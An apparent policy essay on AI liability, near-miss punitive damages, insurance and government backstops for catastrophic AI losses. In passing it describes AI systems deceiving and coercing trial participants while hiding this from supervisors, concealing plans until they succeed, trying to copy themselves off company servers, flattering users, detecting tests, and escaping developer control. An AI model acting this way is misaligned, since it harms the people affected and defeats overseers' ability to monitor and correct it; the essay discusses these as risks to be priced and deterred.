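*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes basing the damages on the size of the risk. In one example, a company uses AI to run a trial of a risky drug. The AI cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

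The $2 billion award makes the company face the whole risk only if an accident of this kind was nearly certain. If the chance was 10%, the company would have expected to pay $200 million on average when it decided to use the AI, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

As a general rule, the court should divide the expected loss from the catastrophe by the probability of the warning accident, and add the result to the damages for that accident. Suppose an AI has a 1 in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If the warning accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the court should add $10 billion.

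A fuller formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With different letters, it is

punitive damages = U × (c ÷ C) × (e ÷ E)

U is the expected loss for which nobody could collect damages, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it before using the AI. The victim's actual loss is c, and C is the total loss the developer should have expected from accidents it could pay for. In the example above, U is $10 million. If the accident costs its victims $50 million, C is a thousandth of that, or $50,000, so c ÷ C is 1,000. Multiplying U by 1,000 again gives $10 billion.

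The last term reflects how far the accident and a catastrophe share causes. If precautions that halve the risk of this accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, e is 1. If they lower the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, e is 0.2. E is the average of e for all the accidents the AI might cause. An accident in which an AI hid its plans from its supervisors would probably have a much higher e than one in which it misread a map, and would lead to much higher damages for the same injury.

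The formula also discourages a company from preventing only the visible accidents. If the company halves the chance of the warning accident but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, the charge per accident doubles to $20 billion, so its expected payment stays at $10 million.

### When warnings are too rare

This works only as long as the company can pay. The charge covers the whole risk only if the ratio of near misses to catastrophes is at least the ratio of the loss to what the company can pay. In the $10 trillion example, if the company can pay $10 billion, a near miss must be at least 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe, which is the ratio the example assumes.

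For extinction the ratio is much higher. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, the deaths of all Americans would cost about $3,400 trillion. If a company could pay only $1 trillion, near misses would have to be 3,400 times as likely as extinction for their damages to cover the full charge. If the chance of extinction was above 1 in 3,400, the damages would bankrupt the company even if a near miss was certain to happen, so it would be judgment-proof against near misses too. Near-miss liability therefore works best for risks far below the 1% in Jones's examples.

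Lawsuits may be too slow for a fast takeoff. In the example of a software loop that reaches a singularity after 31 months, a three-year lawsuit over an accident in the first month would end too late. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that a very fast takeoff would leave no time for court cases to teach companies what to expect, and therefore prefers a law passed in advance. Companies that expect to pay may take more care before anyone has won a case.

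A law passed in advance is less useful if a takeoff gives no warning. An AI might go from too weak to do serious harm to capable enough to hide its plans until they succeed, with no near miss in between. A company that expected this would have little reason to fear the damages. Weil told Filan that even capable systems might fail visibly. Some may care only about a short-term goal and not mind getting caught afterwards. Others may act before they are ready because they expect their developers to change their goals. But Weil concedes that if companies can be confident that near misses won't happen, governments need other policies.

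The proposal therefore depends on how takeoff happens. There should be plenty of near misses to charge developers for if progress comes in many small pieces, as Hanson expects, but there may be none if it comes in one large jump inside a single project, as Yudkowsky thinks possible. Yudkowsky nevertheless said that Hanson's scheme might help if every country enforced it.

Many near misses would also have no victim. If a company's staff caught an AI trying to copy itself to outside computers and stopped it, nobody outside the company would have a loss to sue over. Such cases are most likely early in a software explosion, before the models are released.

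### Objections and replies

Juries would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Weil replies that every safety rule rests on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury at least knows how the AI failed. A tax on dangerous AI would require the estimate before anyone had seen a failure. Weil also thinks that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average. This second argument is weaker when awards are near the limit of what companies can pay. If the right award is $10 billion and juries choose $1 billion or $19 billion equally often, the average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $10 billion will pay only $5.5 billion on average.

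A country's courts may be unable to hold foreign developers liable. The country can make them accept its courts' jurisdiction as a condition of selling there. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would take a step toward this by requiring foreign developers to register an agent before offering their AI in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The requirement would not cover an AI that a foreign company used only in its own research. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the US and China, would enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

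Heavy damages also give companies a strong reason to hide accidents, and raising the damages to make up for hidden cases would strengthen that reason. Accidents that harm outsiders are harder to hide because the victims know they have suffered a loss, although they may not know that an AI caused it. A law could also require companies to report accidents, with lower damages for prompt reports. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses a stronger incentive, immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Full immunity would encourage openness but also remove the financial reason to prevent accidents.

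Finally, liability might be so high that it amounts to a ban. The expected cost of a 1 in a million chance of killing all Americans is $3.4 billion, which a leading AI company could afford, but at a 1% chance it rises to $34 trillion, which no company could. Weil thinks this is the right result when the risks are greater than the benefits, and would like companies to wait if better safety tools are a few months away.

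But companies capture only part of the benefits. Suppose an AI would bring society $50 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep $10 billion, and the expected harm is $20 billion. The AI is worth building, yet a company that had to pay for all the harm would not build it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worry that strict liability would hinder innovation in this way. They see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. Weil would rather subsidise useful AI directly than exempt its developers from paying for harm. Subsidies are better in principle, though a government would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the risks.

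Liability also does not cover the harm that companies do by making their rivals hurry. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care. If OpenAI's next system hurts someone, no court would hold Meta responsible. This limits how much liability can slow a race between companies.

### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration relies on existing liability law more than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making AI's creators liable was the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing, a White House task force told companies to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It threatened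 unspecified consequences (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Existing law may be inadequate. The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that builds a model and the business that uses it. When several companies are liable for the same injury, most states let the victim collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then sue the others for their share.

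Punitive damages for near misses would need a much larger legal change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In Weil's drug trial, they would be 200 times the compensation. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases that escape liability, but courts have not adopted the idea. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to act than courts.

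Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI companies:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).
- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
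- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Trahan's draft comes closest to the strict liability that Hanson and Weil want. The Hawley–Murphy bill would leave courts to decide what is reasonable, as they do in negligence cases. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business using an AI could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, but the victim could still pursue the business if the developer was bankrupt. All three proposals concern harm that has already happened, while Hanson and Weil would also make developers pay for the catastrophe that might have followed.

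States could go further on their own. A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers (The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*). A single state that adopted Weil's punitive damages could influence companies that do business there. But some proposals in Congress would override state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would combine new federal claims for negligence and strict liability with limits on state AI rules (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections. Weil wants any federal safety law to include a clause that preserves the right to sue under state law, because a judge might otherwise decide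 that the federal rules had replaced that right.

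## Private insurance for catastrophic AI losses

Hanson wants AI companies to carry insurance or otherwise show that they could pay damages for near misses. In the earlier example, those damages ranged from $60 million to $394 billion. An insurer could easily cover the smaller sum, but the larger is about twenty times the most that private insurers seem able to provide for any one company.

Insurance could also prevent accidents, because an insurer that has to pay for them has a reason to make the companies it insures more careful. But this works only for risks insurers are willing to cover.

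### What makes a risk insurable

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers look for many policyholders whose losses are independent of each other. The losses should be accidental, with a clear time, place, amount and cause. Insurers must be able to calculate the chance of a loss, charge a price customers can afford, and hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. A fast AI takeoff could fail all of these tests, which house fires usually pass.

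Insurers normally estimate the chance of a loss from past claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to influence prices. After a year at that rate, agents can complete tasks about eight times as long. If capability doubled every month, the systems in use at the end of a one-year policy would be about 4,000 times as capable as those in use when the insurer set the price.

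Past data can also make the risk look smaller than it is. According to a rough estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use of AI grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. An insurer that looked only at frequency might cut its premiums just as very large losses became more likely.

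An insurer has to hold more capital when losses are likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. Claims average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, $200 million is enough to pay all claims in more than 99% of years. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, average claims are the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay them in the one year in a hundred when it fails. If investors want a 10% return on this capital, each business has to pay about $1.1 million a year for $10 million of cover, compared with $120,000 if the failures are independent.

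The AI market is closer to the second case than most markets are. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because the model was flattering users and sometimes reinforcing their delusions. A more harmful mistake of this kind could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Many developers keep a second company's model ready as a backup, but this helps more with an obvious breakdown than with bad decisions that nobody notices for weeks.

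The largest losses would exceed insurers' capital. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States more than $10 trillion in health-related losses alone. Insurers also invest their capital in the wider economy, so a disaster that caused a market crash would shrink that capital just as claims arrived.

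### Adverse selection and moral hazard

If insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, the careful ones may stop buying insurance, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose half the companies selling an AI financial adviser have expected losses of $100,000 a year, and the other half, which skipped the safety filters, have expected losses of $500,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge them all about $300,000. A careful company that would pay at most $200,000 goes without cover, so the insurer is left with the careless companies and has to raise the price to $500,000.

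Testing can help insurers assess AI risk. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from AI models of similar ability and age, the results varied dramatically, mostly because the models had different safeguards. But insurers may not be looking closely enough. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another, only one business in five reported mature controls for autonomous agents. Insurers may choose customers who manage risk better than most, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

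Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance a year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, and a monitoring system costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the system saves an average of $5 million a year and is worth buying. If an insurer covers $900 million of the loss, the laboratory's own saving falls to $500,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the system. The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $4.5 million for laboratories that install the monitoring, but it has to know that the monitoring works.

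Insurance can tempt outsiders too. Kidnappers may demand more if they know a victim has ransom insurance, and hackers may do the same with insured companies. Trout thinks insurers will always find deliberate misuse harder to control than accidents.

### How insurers can reduce risk

A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one, and compulsory insurance can partly correct this. Suppose a start-up has assets of $5 billion and a 0.1% chance a year of causing $20 billion of damage. It would lose only $5 million a year on average, so it gains $2.5 million a year by halving the risk. If the law requires it to insure the full $20 billion, the insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year. Halving the risk could then save the company $10 million a year.

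For insurance to make AI companies safer, insurers need to charge safer companies less. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers of American anaesthetists pooled confidential claims, which doctors used to work out safer practices. The insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely considered a major cause, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements in medicine.

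Insurers can also demand an audit before they offer cover. In 1894, when electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify products. Trout and colleagues propose using AI test results in place of missing claims data. Tests would have to be frequent, because a company can change its AI system many times during a one-year policy. They would also be less reliable for a model that detects when it is being tested.

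Policy conditions are simpler to enforce. Cyber insurers already require customers to use more than a password to log in, and AI insurers could require protection against hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Even a crude price could help. If premiums rose with the amount of AI a company deployed, the company would have a reason to expand more slowly, though not to make each system safer.

Shared research is the hardest of these methods for competing insurers, because a rival can use the results without paying for them. Cyber insurers sold policies for decades before several large ones set up a company to pool their data in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers lose less by sharing, because their data will go out of date within months.

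Liability insurers can also cut their costs without making anyone safer. They sometimes hire lawyers who help a customer keep incriminating evidence out of court, which lowers the damages but prevents others from learning what went wrong. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a customer is liable whether or not it was careless, so hiding evidence of carelessness saves less money.

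### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout (2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. For that to happen, companies must have a reason to take too little care that their insurers do not share, and insurers must find it worthwhile to reduce that carelessness. Trout compares several kinds of risk.

| Risk | Apparent effect of insurance |
|---|---|
| Car accidents, for drivers who chose to let their insurer monitor them | These drivers became 30% safer |
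| Small, frequent pollution | At best a slight improvement, and sometimes more pollution |
| Oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Less harm |
| Cyberattacks | Mixed: insurers spread basic protections but also helped customers hide evidence |
| Terrorism | Insurers had not priced in an attack like that of 11 September 2001, and afterwards affordable cover became scarce |

The pattern suggests that insurers do most to prevent large, rare accidents. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers are also better at prevention than general ones. Mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, are best because the members pay for each other's mistakes.

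Trout finds that leading AI companies could improve a lot, mainly at preventing catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already punish a company whose product often fails them, but they give much less thought to a remote chance of disaster. The companies are also racing each other, and their safety research partly benefits rivals. The founder most willing to build a dangerous system may be the one who most underestimates the danger.

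Trout does not consider inability to pay one of the main problems. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion bill, though many start-ups could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that insurers could cover. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe costing several trillion dollars. Even the richest companies therefore have this problem, and insurance can do little about it in their case.

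Insurers have priced some rare risks well, including nuclear accidents and deaths from pandemics. They did badly with risks they had not thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the business closures during Covid-19. Their ability to price AI losses would depend heavily on how a takeoff happens. In a smooth takeoff, they could raise prices or tighten conditions at each renewal, but if capabilities jumped in the middle of the year, they would be committed to a price set for a much weaker system.

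### What nuclear insurance shows

In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) was more hopeful about insurers as regulators, relying mainly on the example of nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, has a monopoly on compulsory liability cover for nuclear plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and advises their owners. Because of its monopoly, no rival can poach the customers it has made safer. Trout expected insurers of catastrophic AI risks to behave similarly, and thought they might do better than public institutions currently could, without replacing them.

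Nuclear insurers' record on pricing supports this. They estimated one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's would mean one every 200 years. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

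The record on prevention is less clear. American Nuclear Insurers already covered Three Mile Island when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. Trout accepts in the 2025 paper that sceptics have a point, although nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the insurer. Safety improved markedly after the accident, when plant owners set up a body to inspect each other's plants and a mutual that insured only its members. The inspectors once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing on warnings the company had ignored.

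Some of those warnings went to the federal regulator, which could take away a plant's licence. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence for combining insurance with strong regulation than for relying on insurance alone. Nuclear technology also changes more slowly than AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a nuclear plant, putting it into use and learning from the results takes about 50 years, compared with about eight months for an AI agent. Plant owners organised themselves only after a major accident, and in a fast takeoff that might be too late.

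### The market in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed guide to the new market, but many of its 37 authors have a commercial interest in it. Trout and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and runs a safety standard that the report assesses. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's Analytics, which models risks for insurers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be customers, each employ one author. Weil is another author. The report discloses the conflict over the standard, and says that its authors do not necessarily agree with all of it. (Trout's 2025 paper says that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company did not fund it.)

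Most insurance cover for AI is still unintentional. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from general policies that did not mention AI. Insurers had not charged for this risk and often could not tell how much of it they had taken on.

Insurers are now removing coverage for AI losses. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year. Since January 2026, insurers in many states have been able to use a standard form that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

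Specialist insurers sell some of this cover back, with limits of up to $50 million. Their policies cover losses from causes such as false statements by an AI, leaked data and copyright claims. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. To limit the risk of many claims at once, insurers also exclude large failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. This leaves customers without cover for the kind of failure that a faulty new model would cause. It can also be hard to prove whether the model or the customer's own software caused a loss.

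Audits are developing alongside the policies. Trout and colleagues compare four sets of rules. One, from the American standards agency NIST, is voluntary guidance, and the other three offer certificates. Only AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's own standard, requires an AI system to reach set scores in tests, which auditors repeat every quarter. These tests make it more useful to an insurer than a review of a company's paperwork. But it applies to businesses that use AI agents and has no rules for the laboratories that build the models.

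Much less is known about the laboratories' own insurance. Trout lists the types of policies that AI developers typically hold, but not which companies hold them or for how much. These policies cover professional mistakes, injuries and property damage, and sometimes security failures. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude nuclear and radiological harm, acts resembling war and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for each claim. Alphabet and Microsoft have captives, which are insurers owned by the business they insure. A captive can set money aside, but the corporate group that owns it still bears any loss.

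Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, tests and standards. This would be at least twenty times the highest limit now on offer. They expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

### Compulsory cover and its limits

Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most $20 billion for one company in any industry. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, seem to be in the low billions. A few companies combine several policies, but Trout doubts that any total exceeds $20 billion. Trout based this estimate on a rough survey of what companies have bought and did not calculate what insurers could afford.

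The practical limit is far lower for AI catastrophes. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, compared with 0.5% or less for typical cyber insurance. At those rates, $300 million of AI catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

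Even so, Trout recommends requiring the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for a short list of catastrophes, including biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and their insurer would need a high credit rating. Because the market would not supply this much cover, the companies would have to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force insurers to pool their money and provide the cover. Either way, a single specialist insurer could monitor the whole industry. Trout expects very little from a broader rule requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm.

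The proposal would make rivals pay for each other's accidents, giving them a good reason to check each other's work. But a mutual with five or six members has little protection against a flaw that all their models share. The members would also supply most of the expertise used to judge them, and might agree to be lenient with each other. Trout relies on the credit rating to prevent this, which assumes that a rating agency would notice the leniency.

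Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has proposed requiring leading AI laboratories to carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. Trout expects AI cover to run out at $500 million and puts the upper limit for any industry at $20 billion. If six laboratories each needed $100 billion of cover, their policies would total more than half the capital of all American property and liability insurers. If anyone offered that cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10%, each laboratory would pay $6 billion to $10 billion a year.

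A mutual insurer could make the lower figure workable. Six laboratories could build a $10 billion fund, enough for one very large claim, by contributing about $1.7 billion each. A $100 billion fund would require about $17 billion from each. Alphabet or Microsoft could raise that much, but small developers could not, so requiring the larger fund would also exclude them from the market.

Damages for near misses would quickly use up insurance cover. In the earlier example of a one in a million chance of a $10 trillion loss, a single warning accident would cost the developer an extra $10 billion in damages, all of McCluskey's lower figure. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, but Weil wants courts to award more of them.

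If nobody sold the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. Trout opposes stopping AI development for this reason, and a government that wanted a pause could order one directly instead of leaving the decision to insurers. A requirement that started near $2 billion and rose as the mutual built up its fund would be more practical than one that started at $10 billion, though in a fast takeoff the danger could grow much faster than the fund.

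## Government as insurer of last resort

Private insurers cannot cover the largest AI losses. After a disaster, a government can hardly refuse to help the victims or let a vital industry collapse, even if it promised beforehand not to intervene. Trout therefore describes the state as society's insurer of last resort. Governments often charge nothing for this protection, so companies that expect a rescue buy less insurance and take less care, a problem economists call charity hazard.

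Suppose a company has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and expects the government to pay $7 billion of it. Full insurance would cost at least $50 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $15 million, so it does not buy insurance. A safety measure that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $25 million of expected damage. But the measure would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $7.5 million, so the company does not adopt it either.

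Trout thinks AI companies could count on a rescue if a disaster was large enough to force an emergency response and the government considered the industry critical to the economy or national security. The second condition looks more and more likely to hold. Even without a bailout, emergency services, cheap loans and government contracts can shift costs to taxpayers. But a disaster could also turn the public against the industry and bring harsh regulation, and Trout found that such help was quite limited after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

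A government that acknowledges it will cover such losses can charge for the coverage. If it charged the company in the example $35 million a year for its $7 billion share, and half that with the safety measure, the measure would save the company $25 million a year in total and be worth buying. The government could also attach conditions, such as the security requirements and transparency rules that Trout and colleagues suggest.

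### Three layers for nuclear accidents

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what plant owners can owe the public after an accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money now comes in layers:

- Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each plant site.
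- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can raise the combined limit of both layers to about $16.3 billion.
- Above that limit, the owners owe nothing more. Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the law does not say where the money would come from.

Congress has promised only to consider relief beyond the second layer, though Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the rest. They use an older figure of about $13 billion for the second layer.

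| Damage to the public | Insurers pay | Reactor owners pay jointly | Cost per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $83.7 billion |

The last row is plausible, since the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan reportedly did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. That disaster involved three reactors, for which the American limit would be $47.8 billion. Payment could also be slow. The law limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so owners would need about two years to pay for the $5 billion accident and more than six to pay their full share of the largest.

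No American accident has reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

### Why owners watch each other

In the second layer, the owner of the damaged reactor pays no more than the owner of any other reactor. Suppose a safety measure would remove a 1% chance of the $5 billion accident. It would save the owners a total of $45 million on average, but the owner who paid for it would save less than $500,000 of that, apart from the value of its own plant. The other owners therefore have good reason to insist on the measure. But each of them would also save less than $500,000, so none has much reason to pay for inspections alone, and they need a shared inspector.

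Congress added the second layer in 1975, but the owners set up their inspection body and mutual insurer only after the Three Mile Island accident, so joint payment alone was not enough to prompt them. Trout attributes the delay partly to timing, because owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, whereas members of a mutual pay premiums in advance.

Companies that share a reputation have another reason to watch each other, but this does not always serve the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. AI companies with a common fund might likewise check each other's safety but also help each other hide failures. Any such fund should therefore come with a duty to report incidents to someone outside the industry.

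### Terrorism insurance

The US federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Before 11 September 2001, most commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and insurers then began to exclude terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and promised to share their losses.

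The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how the programme splits losses between insurers and the government. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the remaining loss, provided the whole industry's losses exceed $200 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year, including the insurers' share.

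Suppose one insurer with $2 billion of eligible premiums bears the entire loss from an attack. Its deductible is $400 million, so it pays all of a $300 million loss. If the loss is $5 billion, it pays $1.32 billion and the government pays $3.68 billion. A $100 billion loss would fall on many insurers. If they shared it in proportion to their premiums, their deductibles would total roughly $59 billion. They would pay about $67 billion in all, and the government about $33 billion.

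Taxpayers may get much of this back. If the industry's losses stay below a threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later commercial premiums, according to the magazine AI Frontiers. PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026* puts that threshold at $58.7 billion. A surcharge would therefore follow the $5 billion attack, but careful and careless businesses would both pay it.

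Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's promise, and they earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. The Treasury finds that terrorism cover is still widely available and affordable, so the programme has achieved its main aim. But Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

The programme would cover few AI catastrophes, because the Treasury has to certify that people carried out an attack to coerce the public or influence the government. A terrorist attack that used AI to shut down a power grid could meet this test, but an AI's escape from its developer's control would not, nor would a faulty update that disabled thousands of businesses.

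### A fee for each training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a federal programme designed for AI. The government would take over developers' liability for the largest disasters and charge them for it in advance. The government would deal with developers directly, because working through insurers would give it less control over developers' incentives.

Any developer training a model above a certain level of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would rise with effective compute. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. If the agency put the cost of one disaster at $2 trillion and the chance that a training run would lead to it at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $200 million.

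Nobody has the loss data to calculate that chance, so Trout would survey experts regularly, perhaps once a year. The survey would include the developers, who know things about their own models that a government inspector might miss. They could share their view of the risk without revealing the technical secrets behind it.

Developers have a reason to understate the danger. To counter this, Trout would pay people for their answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a certain training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Respondents answer yes or no, and also predict how many others will say yes. If the average prediction is 15% but 30% say yes, "yes" is twice as common as predicted and earns a reward. "No" is less common than predicted, at 70% instead of 85%, and scores badly.

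This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect that belief to be more common than the average respondent predicts, and so expects "yes" to score well. The method works only if respondents believe most others will be honest. Trout would therefore make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and reward whistleblowers.

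The reward would have to be very large to outweigh a fee of hundreds of millions of dollars. Alternatively, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Understating the risk would then lower only rivals' fees. But the developer could gain by exaggerating the risk to raise those fees, which is another reason to rely mostly on independent experts.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, and let developers help choose the projects. Under a method called quadratic financing, the total funding for a project is

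(√c1 + √c2 + …)²

where c1, c2 and so on are the developers' contributions. If one company gives $6 million, the project gets $6 million and no public money. If six companies give $1 million each, it gets $36 million, of which the government pays $30 million. Public money therefore goes mainly to research that many developers find useful. The method needs protection against companies that agree to fund each other's projects just to collect the extra money.

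Developers pay the fee before training starts, so unlike damages for near misses, it could influence them even if a catastrophe came without any near misses first. Trout also expects the fee to cause fewer lawsuits and make it clearer to companies which risks to reduce.

The pricing is much less convincing. If the fee depends only on effective compute, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one with a model of the same size. Trout criticises the government's old nuclear fees for a similar fault, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power. Setting a fee for each developer would need evidence about that developer's safeguards as well as opinions about models in general. Trout accepts that the survey method and quadratic financing need more testing.

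### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A payment of $158 million for each of 95 reactors raises $15 billion. Six AI companies paying the same amount each would raise less than $1 billion, and they would need to pay $2.5 billion each to match the nuclear fund. The largest could afford this. Each company would also have a stronger reason to watch the others, since it would bear a sixth of any shared loss instead of about a hundredth.

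The first layer would be easier to copy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of insurance, not far below the $500 million for a nuclear site.

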